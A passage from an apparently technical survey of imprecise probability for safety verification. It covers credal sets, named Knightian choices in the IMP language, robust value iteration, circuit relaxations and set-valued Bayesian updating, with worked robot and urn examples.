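A short list of equations describes these sets completely. Write x ⊕ y for a choice between x and y that nature makes, and x +ₚ y for a coin that gives x with probability p. Both operations ignore the order of their options, once one swaps p for 1 − p, and a choice between x and x is just x. They also satisfy

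x +ₚ (y ⊕ z) = (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (x +ₚ z).

A choice that nature makes only if the coin lands one way is equivalent to a choice that nature makes in advance for that case. Two expressions are equal under the full list exactly when they describe the same credal set, so engineers can simplify a component by algebra without changing its bounds.

### Models that sometimes give no answer

A realistic component may also be partial. Suppose the model of the robot covers only dry roads, the road is wet with probability 0.1, and on a dry road a move succeeds with probability 0.75. The model assigns probability 0.675 to the robot being in the middle and 0.225 to it being at the kerb, and leaves the remaining 0.1 unassigned. Weights that may sum to less than 1 form a *subdistribution*.

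Mio and colleagues write ⋆ for "no answer" and study three ways to add it to convex sets. The three differ in the extra laws that ⋆ satisfies.

| Extra laws | What the set contains | The robot's move, with a 0.1 chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Subdistributions | 0.675 middle, 0.225 kerb, 0.1 no answer |
| x ⊕ ⋆ = x, and x +ₚ ⋆ = ⋆ | Full distributions, or nothing at all | No answer |
| x ⊕ ⋆ = x | Subdistributions, and with each one every smaller one | Anything up to 0.675 middle and 0.225 kerb |

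The law x +ₚ ⋆ = ⋆ is called the *black-hole* law, because any chance of getting no answer, however small, makes the whole result ⋆. Systems with this law are common in the semantics of probabilistic programs, but Mio and colleagues point out that the law is too strong for many purposes. It also prevents any sensible measure of distance between models. A mixture that is 99.9999% x should be very close to x, but the law makes the mixture equal to ⋆, however near 100% the share of x is. So x must be at distance zero from ⋆, and since this holds for every x, all models count as the same model.

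Dropping the black-hole law and keeping x ⊕ ⋆ = x leads to what Mio and colleagues call *⊥-closed* sets. If such a set contains a subdistribution, it also contains every subdistribution that gives each outcome the same weight or less. These sets form a monad that does support a useful distance.

Dalrymple notes that AI safety researchers independently arrived at much the same structure. Kosoy and Appel call the sets "homogeneous ultracontributions" in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, their theory of how an agent can reason about a physical world that includes the agent. Dalrymple describes them as non-empty, closed, convex, ⊥-closed sets of subdistributions. Mio and colleagues require their sets to have finitely many corners, which is stricter than being closed. For example, a ball defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence over three outcomes is closed but has a curved edge, so it fails their condition.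 Dalrymple asks whether a single definition could cover both versions.

The meaning of "no answer" (⋆) matters a great deal for a safety certificate. The law x ⊕ ⋆ = x makes a choice between x and no answer equivalent to x alone. This is right if ⋆ marks a branch that can't happen. It is also right for a program that may run forever, if the specification only forbids wrong answers, because a program that never finishes never gives one.

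But if ⋆ means that the model doesn't cover the situation, the same law is dangerous. Suppose the road may be wet or dry and we have no probability for rain. The law then makes the partial model equal to the dry-road model, and a verifier would certify the robot as if rain were impossible. With a known 0.1 chance of rain, the ⊥-closed set gives the middle of the road an upper probability of 0.675, but the true value could be 0.775 if wet moves always succeed.

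⊥-closed sets can't give a positive lower bound on any probability either, because they always contain the subdistribution that assigns no weight to any outcome. A modeller who uses ⋆ for gaps in the model should therefore choose the version without extra laws, treat "no answer" as an ordinary outcome, and count it as harm in the specification.

### Independent parts that give different answers in different orders

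Convex sets have another problem, unrelated to partiality. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pass a traffic island on the left or the right. A cyclist coming the other way also picks a side. She can't see the coin, and we assign no probabilities to her choice.

If the modeller lists the cyclist first, each of her two choices gives a probability of 1/2 that she meets the robot, so the credal set contains only that value. If the modeller lists the coin first, the chaining rule allows a different member of the cyclist's set for heads than for tails. She can then always meet the robot or always avoid it, so the probability of meeting ranges from 0 to 1. The order therefore determines whether the bound is exact or vacuous, even though neither component uses the other's result.

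A monad is *commutative* if two steps that don't use each other's results can always be swapped without changing the result. The distribution and powerset monads are commutative, but the monad of convex sets isn't. This is a serious defect for a large world model, because one would like to draw the components as boxes, with arrows for the information that passes between them. Such a drawing doesn't specify an order for unconnected boxes. If their order matters, the drawing has no definite meaning, and the certificate depends on the order in which someone entered the components.

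Finding a distributive law would not have been enough, because the combination of two commutative monads may not be commutative even when such a law exists, as Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) point out in *Compositional imprecise probability*.

Simply adding commutativity to the other laws doesn't work either. Writing +½ for a fair coin, one can then argue as follows:

- t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) +½ (t ⊕ u), because the coin makes no difference;
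- = (t ⊕ u) +½ (u ⊕ t), because the order of nature's options doesn't matter;
- = (t +½ u) ⊕ (u +½ t), because the coin and the choice can swap places;
- = (t +½ u) ⊕ (t +½ u), because the order of the coin's sides doesn't matter;
- = t +½ u, because the two options are now identical.

The conclusion is that an unknown choice is the same as a fair coin flip. Applied to Ellsberg's urn, this would replace "between 0 and 60 green balls" with an even chance of 0 or 60, making the probability of drawing green exactly 1/3. This removes all the Knightian uncertainty, even though every step seemed harmless.

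Researchers avoid the problem by giving up different laws. Those who use convex sets give up the third step. Others drop the rule that a choice between identical options changes nothing, or the corresponding rule for coin flips. Modellers would use each of these rules without thinking.

### One unknown or two

Liell-Cock and Staton trace the problem to an ambiguity about what counts as the same unknown. They illustrate it with two short programs that each flip a fair coin and then draw from an urn containing only balls marked "true" and "false", in unknown proportion.

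- On heads, the result is red if the ball says "true" and green if it says "false".
- On tails, the result is red if the ball says "true" and blue if it says "false".

One program uses a single draw for both cases. If the urn contains only "true" balls, the result is certainly red. If it contains only "false" balls, the result is green or blue with probability 1/2 each. Every other urn gives a mixture of these two distributions, so the credal set is a line segment.

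In the other program, heads and tails use different urns. Each urn may contain only "true" balls or only "false" balls, which gives four extreme cases:

| Urn for heads | Urn for tails | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| false | true | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| false | false | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the line segment is one of its diagonals.

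The two credal sets give every event the same lower and upper probability. In both, the probability of red ranges from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of green and blue each range from 0 to 1/2. The sets differ only in the expectations they allow. Suppose a bet pays £10 on green, loses £10 on blue and pays nothing on red. Its expected value is exactly zero with one urn, because green and blue are always equally likely, but can be anything from −£5 to £5 with two urns.

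The usual rules for rewriting programs also turn the program with one draw into the program with two. We can move the single draw after the coin toss and copy it into both branches, since each branch needs it. We then rename the variable in the tails branch, which should make no difference. Next, we add an unused draw to each branch, so that both contain the same two draws, and move the pair back before the toss. No step is obviously wrong, but the program now has two separate draws. The problem arises when the draw is copied, because afterwards nothing records that both copies refer to the same urn.

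### Naming the unknown choices

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving every unknown choice a name. Two draws refer to the same unknown if they share a name, and are unrelated otherwise. Copying a draw into two branches now copies its name too, and renaming the variable that holds the result doesn't change the choice's name.

Formally, let A be the set of names that a component uses. If each choice has two options, there are 2^|A| ways to settle all of them. The component is a function

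t : {ways to settle the choices in A} → {distributions over outcomes}.

Once every named choice is settled, only chance remains, and the ordinary distribution monad handles it. The credal set is formed last, as the convex hull of the function's values. In the example, one name gives the two ends of the segment, and two names give the four corners of the quadrilateral.

This construction is a *graded monad*. Each component has a label called a *grade*, which here lists the component's names. Chaining two components combines their lists, after renaming any names that clash.

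The cyclist's case now gives the correct answer. Her choice has one name, and she meets the robot with probability 1/2 however that choice is settled, whether the coin comes first or second. The argument that turned an unknown choice into a fair coin now fails at its second line. Swapping the options of a named choice is valid only if one also swaps what "true" and "false" mean for that name. The argument made the swap for only one outcome of the coin, although both outcomes used the same choice.

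The names add information that the credal set lacks, but Liell-Cock and Staton prove that a description with less information wouldn't work. Adding any further equation between components would either make two different credal sets equal or break the rules for combining components.

They also prove that combining components by name gives a credal set that is never larger, and sometimes smaller, than the one obtained by combining their convex sets. It can be smaller because a named choice is the same for every intermediate outcome, whereas chaining convex sets lets nature choose separately for each.

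For the robot, the names "move 1" and "move 2" give a probability of 0.18 to 0.48 of ending in the middle, compared with 0.15 to 0.60 for chained convex sets. A modeller can recover the wider range by splitting "move 2" into "move 2 from the kerb" and "move 2 from the middle". Names therefore let her specify when nature chooses in each component, whereas convex sets fix the same timing for all components.

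The tighter bound is valid only if the names are right. It is too low for a driver who watches the robot and reacts to its position, because her choice needs a separate name for everything she might have seen by the time she acts. Using too few names can exclude the true distribution from the credal set, whereas extra names only enlarge the set, because two choices with different names can still turn out the same. A modeller who doesn't know whether two components share an unknown should therefore use a different name for it in each.

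### IMP

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) turn this theory into a small programming language, IMP, embedded in Haskell. Haskell's compiler checks the *type* of every expression before the program runs. A type usually specifies what sort of value an expression produces, such as a number or text. In IMP, it also lists the names of the unknown choices. For example, the type of the program for Ellsberg's urn includes a ball and the name "split", for the unknown split between green and blue.

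The language has ordinary coin flips with known probabilities and named Knightian flips. Together they can represent an interval of probabilities. For the robot's move, a Knightian flip chooses between 0.6 and 0.9, and an ordinary coin with that probability then decides whether the move succeeds. Mixtures of the two endpoints give every probability in between.

When a programmer chains two components that use the same Knightian name, the compiler rejects the program and reports the duplicate. Liell-Cock and Staton forbid this because it would be unclear whether the second component reuses the result of the first draw or draws again from the same urn. If the compiler silently assumed reuse, two teams that had both picked the name "wind" would link their components by accident. The same name may still appear in two branches of a conditional, as in the program with one urn, because only one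 of the branches runs.

To use a component twice, the programmer attaches a different tag to each use. For example, if a model of the robot's movement has unknowns "f" for forwards and "b" for backwards, tagging its two uses "move1" and "move2" gives "move1.f", "move1.b", "move2.f" and "move2.b". The rest of the program does not have to specify these names, because the compiler works out the full list. A team can therefore replace its component with one that has more unknowns without anyone else having to rewrite anything.

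The type checker also stops a programmer from accidentally getting one exact probability out of a model that contains unknown choices, a mistake that would be easy to make with a credal set. IMP has a function that returns a single probability for each outcome, but the compiler accepts it only for programs whose list of names is empty.

By contrast, noDice, an extension of the probabilistic language Dice, has unnamed non-deterministic flips. Swapping two independent steps in noDice can change the result, though Liell-Cock and Staton acknowledge that its inference algorithms are state of the art.

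These checks catch clashes between names but not wrong assumptions about the world. For example, IMP will accept "move1" and "move2" for a road with a watchful driver and return 0.48. An auditor still has to read the list of names and work out what real unknown each one stands for and what that unknown could react to. The list is short and the compiler guarantees that it is complete, whereas most models have no such list of their independence assumptions.

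IMP also can't directly express the simplest unknown in the example, a motor whose success probability p is fixed but unknown. Expressing it would require each move to draw again from the same urn, which is one of the two readings that the compiler rules out. Drawing once and using the result for both moves describes a motor whose p is either the low endpoint or the high one. The two models happen to give the same bounds for the interval from 0.6 to 0.9. For an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, the single draw describes the good-or-faulty motor from the earlier example, so it gives an upper probability of 0.18 instead of 0.5.

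This happens because the credal set of a program with finitely many named choices always has finitely many corners, while the distributions for a fixed unknown p lie on a curve whose convex hull has infinitely many. Adding more possible values of p brings the bound closer to the right answer, but from below, which is unsafe. Giving each move its own name produces a safe but looser bound, an upper probability of 0.82.

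### Continuous spaces

Everything so far assumes finitely many outcomes. Liell-Cock and Staton leave larger spaces, and programs that make an unlimited number of unknown choices, to future work. For ARIA's programme, Dalrymple wants state spaces that may be continuous and even infinite-dimensional, because the models to combine include differential equations for physical systems.

Closing a set of probability distributions doesn't change its bounds when there are finitely many outcomes, but it can on a continuous space. Suppose a car stops at an unknown distance from the robot, and the model allows 1 metre, 1/2 metre, 1/3 metre and so on. The car never touches the robot under any of these possibilities, so the upper probability of contact is 0. But the distances approach zero, so under the usual notion of convergence the closed set also contains the distribution that puts the car at distance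 zero with certainty, and the upper probability of contact becomes 1. Closing the set doesn't change the bounds on expected values of bounded payoffs that vary continuously with distance, so a modeller can avoid the problem by specifying a gradual penalty for getting close. Specifications with a sharp threshold, such as a ban on contact, need more care.

All the probability can also disappear in a limit. If a car is equally likely to be anywhere on the first n kilometres of an endless road, the probability of finding it on any particular stretch falls towards zero as n grows. The limit is therefore not a distribution, but it can be a subdistribution with no weight anywhere. This may be one reason to consider sets of subdistributions even when no component is partial. Dalrymple's proposed common definition uses *compact* sets of them. Compactness is a stronger condition than closedness, and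 it ensures that a continuous quantity reaches its largest value somewhere in the set.

A more systematic approach comes from *domain theory*, the branch of mathematics that describes computations by the partial information they have produced so far. A computer can't store most real numbers exactly, but it can produce a sequence of shrinking intervals that contain the number. Credal sets can play the same role as these intervals, with smaller sets carrying more information. If each set contains the next, one can stop at any point and have a valid bound, though a looser one than further computation would give. Aryal and colleagues cite recent work by Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian that treats credal sets this way, refining them step by step until they converge.

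Infra-Bayesian sets, which generalise credal sets, have no settled foundation of this kind for combining models. The post *Infra-Bayesian Logic* describes an attempt to build a logic on these sets, and reports finding no suitable *category* (a collection of spaces and maps between them) in which all the desired constructions work.

Until someone solves this, engineers can use a sound abstraction to divide each continuous component into finitely many regions, as in the drone example, and then combine the finite models by name. Each region needs its own names because the success probability may differ between regions. If it can also differ between visits to the same region, each visit needs a new name, and each new name doubles the number of ways to settle the choices.

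## Computing the worst case

A verifier that tries every way of settling a model's unknown choices soon runs out of time. If nature can choose independently at every state and step, the verifier can instead work backwards from the deadline, as in the two-move calculation that gave the robot an upper probability of 0.60. This method is called *robust value iteration*, and most software for interval Markov decision processes uses it.

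### Robust value iteration

Write Vₖ(s) for the highest probability of harm that nature can achieve from state s with k moves left. With no moves left, V₀(s) is 1 if s is a harmful state and 0 otherwise. Each further move adds one step of the recursion:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max { Σ P(s′) Vₖ(s′) : P ∈ 𝒫(s) }.

Here 𝒫(s) is the set of distributions that nature may use in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. If the agent can choose between actions, the verifier computes this maximum for each action and takes the smallest.

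Suppose the robot makes three moves instead of two. Each still succeeds with probability p between 0.6 and 0.9, and a robot that reaches the far side stays there. The table gives the highest probability of ending in the middle, with nature's choice of p in brackets.

| Moves left | At the start | In the middle | At the far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 (p = 0.9) | 0.4 (p = 0.6) | 0 |
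| 2 | 0.60 (p = 0.6) | 0.16 (p = 0.6) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.336 (p = 0.6) | 0.064 (p = 0.6) | 0 |

The values at the start for one and two moves left come from the earlier two-move calculation. The value for three moves left comes from the row above: 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.336.

If nature must fix a value for each move in advance, the verifier can instead try all eight combinations of 0.6 and 0.9. The robot ends in the middle when exactly one of the three moves succeeds. This has probability 0.288 with three low values, 0.192 with one high value, 0.078 with two and 0.027 with three. The upper probability is therefore 0.288, so the robot meets a limit of 0.3 that it would exceed if nature could choose each value after seeing the outcomes of earlier moves.

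For a crossing of 1,000 moves, the recursion needs 1,000 passes over three states, while trying every combination would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs. This reduction depends on rectangularity, because each step of the recursion lets nature choose at one state without regard to its choices elsewhere.

### How nature picks the worst distribution

The maximum in the recursion ranges over infinitely many distributions. When there are only two possible next states, nature picks one end of the interval. When there are more, the verifier can find nature's best choice by sorting:

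1. Give every next state its lowest allowed probability.
2. Sort the next states by Vₖ, with the most harmful first.
3. Go down the list, raising each probability as far as its upper bound allows, until the total is 1.

For example, suppose the robot has two moves left and starts on a slope, so this move might take it all the way across. It stays at the start with probability 0.1 to 0.3, reaches the middle with probability 0.5 to 0.6 and reaches the far side with probability 0 to 0.2. The lowest values add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to assign. With one move left afterwards, the start is the worst place to be (0.9), followed by the middle (0.4). Nature therefore raises the start to 0.3 and the middle to 0.6, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the far side. The result is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.51.

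No other distribution is better for nature, because nature could improve any other one by moving probability from a less harmful state to a more harmful one. The verifier has to sort the states again at every step, since their order can change. When no moves remain afterwards, the middle is worse than the start.

Sorting also avoids listing the corners of the set. If 20 next states each have a probability between 0 and 0.1, the set has 184,756 corners, because each corner gives 0.1 to ten of the states and 0 to the other ten.

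For sets defined by a limit on the total absolute difference from an estimated distribution, *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) gives a method that takes only slightly longer than ordinary value iteration with known probabilities. For general linear constraints, such as "braking is at least twice as likely as accelerating", *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) uses a linear program at each step, which is slower than sorting but still takes polynomial time.

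### When there is no deadline

When a specification has no deadline, for example that a car must never hit the robot, the verifier repeats the recursion until the values settle. PRISM, a widely used verification tool, stops when the values barely change from one step to the next, which can happen long before they are close to the correct answer. Suppose the chance of an accident is at most 0.0000005 per step and the robot runs forever. The upper probability of an accident is 1. But the first step of the recursion changes the value by only 0.0000005, so a verifier that stops at changes below one in a million would return an upper probability close to 0.

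The recursion approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too low. That number is still a valid lower bound on the probability of success, though looser than necessary, but a certificate that uses it as an upper bound on the probability of harm may be wrong.

Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore compute a second sequence of values from above, so that the true answer always lies between the two. Loops make this difficult. If the agent can go back and forth between two states forever, a value that is too high in one state can keep the other too high, and neither comes down. Their algorithm first merges such loops into single states. This works if nature can change how likely a transition is but not whether it is possible.

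Intervals learned from data often break this condition because they start at 0. For models with such intervals, Meggendorfer and colleagues give an efficient rule with a guarantee when the agent maximises a total reward, such as the probability of reaching a goal. When the agent minimises a total reward, such as the probability of harm, they offer either a guarantee or efficiency, but not both.

In some models, nature has no worst choice. To adapt one of their examples, suppose nature chooses a number p, and at each step harm happens with probability p, the robot gets away safely with probability p², and otherwise nothing changes. Harm comes first with probability p/(p + p²), or 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p approaches 0. But when p is exactly 0, nothing ever happens and the risk is 0.

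Learned models have another problem when there is no deadline. Nazeri and colleagues point out that a finite sample can't show that a transition is impossible, so every interval in their models has an upper bound above 0. In the worst case, the system therefore always has some chance of entering an unsafe region, and the lower probability of staying safe for ever is 0.

### Three calculations from one diagram

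If nature has to fix each move's probability in advance, the right answer for the two-move robot is 0.48, but robust value iteration still gives 0.60. To get the tighter bound, software has to track which choices are the same. Liell-Cock and Staton's language IMP does this by compiling each program into a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, one for each coin flip, that ends in "the event happens" or "it doesn't". The diagram stores recurring parts only once, so it can be much smaller than a list of every combination.

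An ordinary flip has known weights, such as 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no. For a Knightian flip, the compiler leaves the weights blank. To calculate a probability, the software starts at the ends of the diagram, with 1 for "happens" and 0 for "doesn't", and works back to the first question. The value at each question is

(weight of yes) × (value of the yes branch) + (weight of no) × (value of the no branch).

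This formula uses only addition and multiplication, so the same code works for any kind of number that can be added and multiplied. IMP uses three kinds, and each gives a different method.

*Enumeration* uses ordinary numbers. It sets each Knightian flip to a certain yes or a certain no and runs the calculation for every combination, which takes 2ᵏ runs for k Knightian flips. The result is exact because the probability is linear in each weight when the others are fixed, and is therefore highest at an end of that weight's range. IMP makes these choices outside the diagram. If it took the maximum at each Knightian question inside the diagram, the same flip could get different answers after heads and after tails, so nature's choice could depend on the coin.

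*Interval arithmetic* replaces each unknown weight with a range and needs only one run. For the two-move robot, one can do this by hand. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The highest possible total for one success and one failure, in either order, is

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The true upper probability can't be higher than this, but the bound is loose because it lets the same move succeed with probability 0.9 and fail with probability 0.4. IMP's version can be looser still, because it gives each outcome of a Knightian flip a weight between 0 and 1 but doesn't require the two weights to sum to 1. In the robot's program, a success can then have a weight of up to 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and a failure up to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The resulting bound is 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

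*Gradient search* uses *dual numbers*, which carry a value together with its rate of change. IMP starts with all Knightian weights at one half. Each run computes how the probability responds to each weight, and IMP then adjusts the weights in the direction that makes the outcome worse and repeats. For the interval from 0.6 to 0.9, the search moves both success probabilities down to 0.6 and correctly finds the worst case, 0.48.

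The search fails for the unreliable robot, whose interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9. It starts with both moves at a success probability of 0.5, which gives the robot a 0.5 probability of ending in the middle. Changing the success probability of either move alone doesn't affect this result, so the rate of change is zero and the search stops there, although the worst case is 0.82. Restarting from random points would probably find the worst case in this small example, but no number of restarts can prove that nothing worse exists. A search can therefore prove that a system is unsafe, since any value it finds belongs to some member of the set, but it can't prove that a system is safe.

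| Method | What the result guarantees | Cost | Two-move robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Exact if nature fixes its choices in advance | 2ᵏ runs for k unknowns | 0.48 |
| Robust value iteration | Exact if nature chooses afresh at each step; otherwise never too low | One pass over the states per move | 0.60 |
| Interval arithmetic | Never too low | One run | 0.72 |
| Gradient search | Never too high | One run per adjustment | 0.48 |

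Liell-Cock and Staton timed their three methods on versions of Ellsberg's urn with up to 15 colours, where each extra colour adds a Knightian flip. Enumeration took roughly twice as long with each added colour. The times for the other two methods grew much more slowly, but gradient search was accurate only up to nine colours.

### Why some worst cases are hard to compute

The difficulty behind the 2ᵏ runs extends beyond one program. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, without rectangularity, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for one fixed policy. A fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

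One such puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every rule in a list such as "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". It can be encoded in a model where chance picks one of the rules and the system checks its letters in turn. Each letter has an unknown probability, between 0 and 1, of counting as true, and "harm" means that the chosen rule is satisfied. The difficulty comes from requiring a letter to have the same probability wherever it appears. Under that requirement, the upper probability of harm is 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If nature can instead choose a new probability at each state, it can make A true in one rule and false in the next. The calculation is then easy, but an upper probability of 1 no longer means that the puzzle has a solution.

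The same puzzle can be represented as a *credal Bayesian network*. An ordinary Bayesian network has arrows between variables, and each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. A credal network replaces each distribution with a credal set.

These networks are also hard because, even when all the probabilities are known, finding the probability of one event can require a sum over exponentially many combinations of the other variables. Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, note that this problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. Liell-Cock and Staton cite Denis Mauá and Fabio Cozman for the result that computing tight bounds on imprecise probabilities is #P-hard in general.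 A method for credal networks has to handle both this sum and the search for the worst distributions.

Under *partial observability*, the robot can't see exactly where it is. Its best action may depend on everything it has observed so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy for a fixed deadline is PSPACE-complete even when every probability is known. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

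Sets of distributions make this worse, because each distribution can imply something different about where the robot is. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) treats the problem as a game with incomplete information. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) considers a finite list of candidate models. In its experiments, computing time rose only slightly with the number of states, and the number of steps was the main obstacle. An earlier method took over 14,000 times as long on average on the problems that both methods finished.

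A verifier that only has to check a finished controller with limited memory can avoid most of this. It can treat the controller's memory as part of the state and run the ordinary recursion, as long as nature may see both the memory and the rest of the state. Nature can also be the one with partial observability. When it has to fix each move's probability in advance, it is in effect a player who can't see the robot, which is why the recursion doesn't give 0.48.

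### Giving nature extra freedom

When the exact answer takes too long to compute, a verifier can solve an easier problem in which nature has more freedom. The extra freedom cannot lower the upper probability, so the result is still a valid upper bound. Wijk and colleagues do this for credal Bayesian networks.

Their method turns the network into a *probabilistic circuit*, a diagram of additions and multiplications that gives the probability of an event. Each addition averages over the values of one variable, using that variable's probabilities as weights. The same probabilities can appear at several additions, and in the original network they must be equal everywhere. Wijk and colleagues drop this requirement, so the software can go through the circuit once, from the bottom up, and choose the worst weights at each addition separately. This takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

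Their example is a disease with three strains, of which only the third is severe. At most 10% of patients have the severe strain. Of those who do, half test positive and between 40% and 80% have symptoms. The clinic treats a patient who has both a positive test and symptoms, or neither. What is the highest probability that a patient has the severe strain and gets no treatment?

The circuit gives 0.07. It reaches this value by setting the probability of symptoms to 40% for severe patients who test positive and 80% for those who test negative. In the original network, the probability of symptoms doesn't depend on the test result, so the test disagrees with the symptoms exactly half the time, however common symptoms are, and the true answer is 0.05.

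Wijk and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for a network in which each variable's probabilities may depend on every variable earlier in the circuit's order. The bound therefore depends on the order. If symptoms come before the test, their probabilities can't depend on the test result, and the bound falls to 0.05. For the two-move robot, neither order helps. The circuit lets the second move's probabilities depend on the first move, so it gives 0.60, the same as robust value iteration.

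On 768 benchmark questions with known exact answers, the circuit's bound was too high by only 0.0018 on average. It took 2 milliseconds per question, plus 6 milliseconds to build the circuit, compared with 626 milliseconds for the exact method. The leading approximate method, ApproxLP, underestimated the answers by 0.05 on average, which is the unsafe direction. On another 192 questions, the exact method ran out of memory, but the circuit still gave a bound about as quickly as before. For a network with 70 variables, building the circuit took nearly five minutes and computing the bound took 4 seconds. The weak point is building the circuit, which can become exponentially large.

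Wijk and colleagues also search for a bad case that the original network allows, starting from the weights obtained from the circuit. The true upper probability must lie between what this search finds and the circuit's bound. For the 70-variable network, the two were 0.09 apart on average. A small gap shows that the circuit's bound is nearly tight, so the search is useful even though it can't certify anything on its own.

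### Software and problem sizes

Meggendorfer and colleagues compared their tool with PRISM on four interval models with 20,000 to 220,000 states. Their tool took 52 to 88 seconds and PRISM took 25 to 111, but only theirs guaranteed that its answer was within one in a million of the true value. They also report solving models with more than a million states in under a minute. On a 15-by-15 grid, their tool took 2 seconds, while an older program that lists every corner of each set hadn't finished after 15 minutes.

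Graphics processors can also speed up the computation, because they let the software update many states at once. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) describes a tool that solved the paper's largest test model in 30 seconds on a graphics processor and 372 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 1,235 seconds for PRISM. But when Meggendorfer and colleagues tried the tool on their own four models, it ran out of memory while loading each one.

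Memory is often the tighter limit. Nazeri and colleagues divided the four-dimensional state space of a robot with friction into 810,000 regions. An interval model with separate entries for each pair of regions would have taken about 80 gigabytes, far more than their laptop had. Storing each coordinate separately reduced this to 3.4 gigabytes. Building the model took between 5.5 minutes and 2.3 hours, depending on the amount of data, but they don't report how long solving it took. The run with the most data certified an 87% probability of success. It used 25,000 samples for each of 7.3 million pairs of region and action, or about 180 billion simulated moves, which nobody could collect from a real robot.

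Treating the coordinates separately saves memory but makes nature's problem harder, because nature picks one distribution per coordinate and the probabilities multiply. Sorting the next states is therefore no longer enough. A verifier can get a sound bound by letting nature choose for the second coordinate after seeing the first, which is the same kind of extra freedom as in the circuits. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives both exact methods and faster but less accurate relaxations.

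A million states is still small for the combined models Dalrymple has in mind, since six components with ten states each already have that many joint states.

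## Updating on observations and the infra-Bayesian rule

So far, every calculation has taken place before the robot sets off. Once it is running, it sees whether its last move worked and gets sensor readings, and it needs a rule for updating its credal set on this information. Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set is the obvious choice, but it can widen the bounds whatever the robot observes, and it can make an agent drop a plan it had good reason to choose. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the agent to its plan, but the agent's updated beliefs then depend on what it stood to gain in situations that never arose.

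### Conditioning every member of the set

If C is the credal set and E is the observation, the ordinary rule gives the new set

C_E = { p(· | E) : p ∈ C and p(E) > 0 },

where p(· | E) is the distribution that Bayes' rule produces from p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the standard assumption about updating sets, and statisticians call it the *generalised Bayes rule*. A member that gave the observation probability zero drops out. All the others stay, however poorly they predicted it.

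Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Let t be the probability of drawing green. Someone draws a ball and reveals only that it isn't blue. The probability that it is red is now (1/3)/(1/3 + t), which is 1 if the urn has no green balls and 1/3 if it has 60. The observation therefore turns the known probability of red, 1/3, into an interval from 1/3 to 1.

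The rule keeps safety bounds valid. If the true distribution belongs to C and the observation occurs, the true conditional distribution belongs to C_E, so the new upper probability of harm is at least the true conditional probability.

But keeping nearly every member can also prevent learning. Suppose the robot's motor is either good, with a success probability of 0.9, or faulty, with 0.1, and the set contains every prior probability of "good" from 0 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds of a good motor by nine. After 100 successes in a row, the posteriors still range from 0 to 1, because for any amount of data, some prior is close enough to 0 to cancel it. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Gong and Meng's *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) likewise shows that nothing can be learned with the generalised Bayes rule without prior information, however strong the data.

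Excluding the most extreme priors solves this problem. If the motor is good with probability at least 0.01, five successes raise the lower probability above 0.99. Peter Walley accepts that completely vacuous priors stay vacuous after updating, but points out that nearly vacuous priors can give reasonable results.

### Dilation

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a bent coin, which lands heads with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1. You learn only whether the two coins match. They match with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 for every p, and both land heads with probability p/2. So

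P(fair coin heads | match) = (p/2)/(1/2) = p.

If the coins don't match, the probability is 1 − p instead. Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, either answer widens the probability of heads on the fair coin from exactly 1/2 to anywhere between 0 and 1, an effect called *dilation*.

Dilation can cost money. Suppose someone who decides by lower expectations can swap 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before she hears the answer, the ticket is worth 50p to her, so she would swap. After either answer, its lower expectation is zero, so she would keep the 40p. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 10p *not* to hear the answer. This can't happen to a Bayesian, because the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. According to the encyclopedia, dilation undermines this result to some extent. It cites work in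 which Bradley and Steele try to save part of the result.

A robot can run into the same problem with a new sensor. Suppose a car is coming with probability 1/2, and the sensor reports correctly with a probability q between 0.4 and 0.9, whether or not there is a car. After the reading "clear", the probability of a car is 1 − q, which lies between 0.1 and 0.6. After the reading "car", the probability is q, which lies between 0.4 and 0.9. If the robot may go only when the upper probability of a car is at most 0.5, it may go before it reads the sensor but not after either reading.

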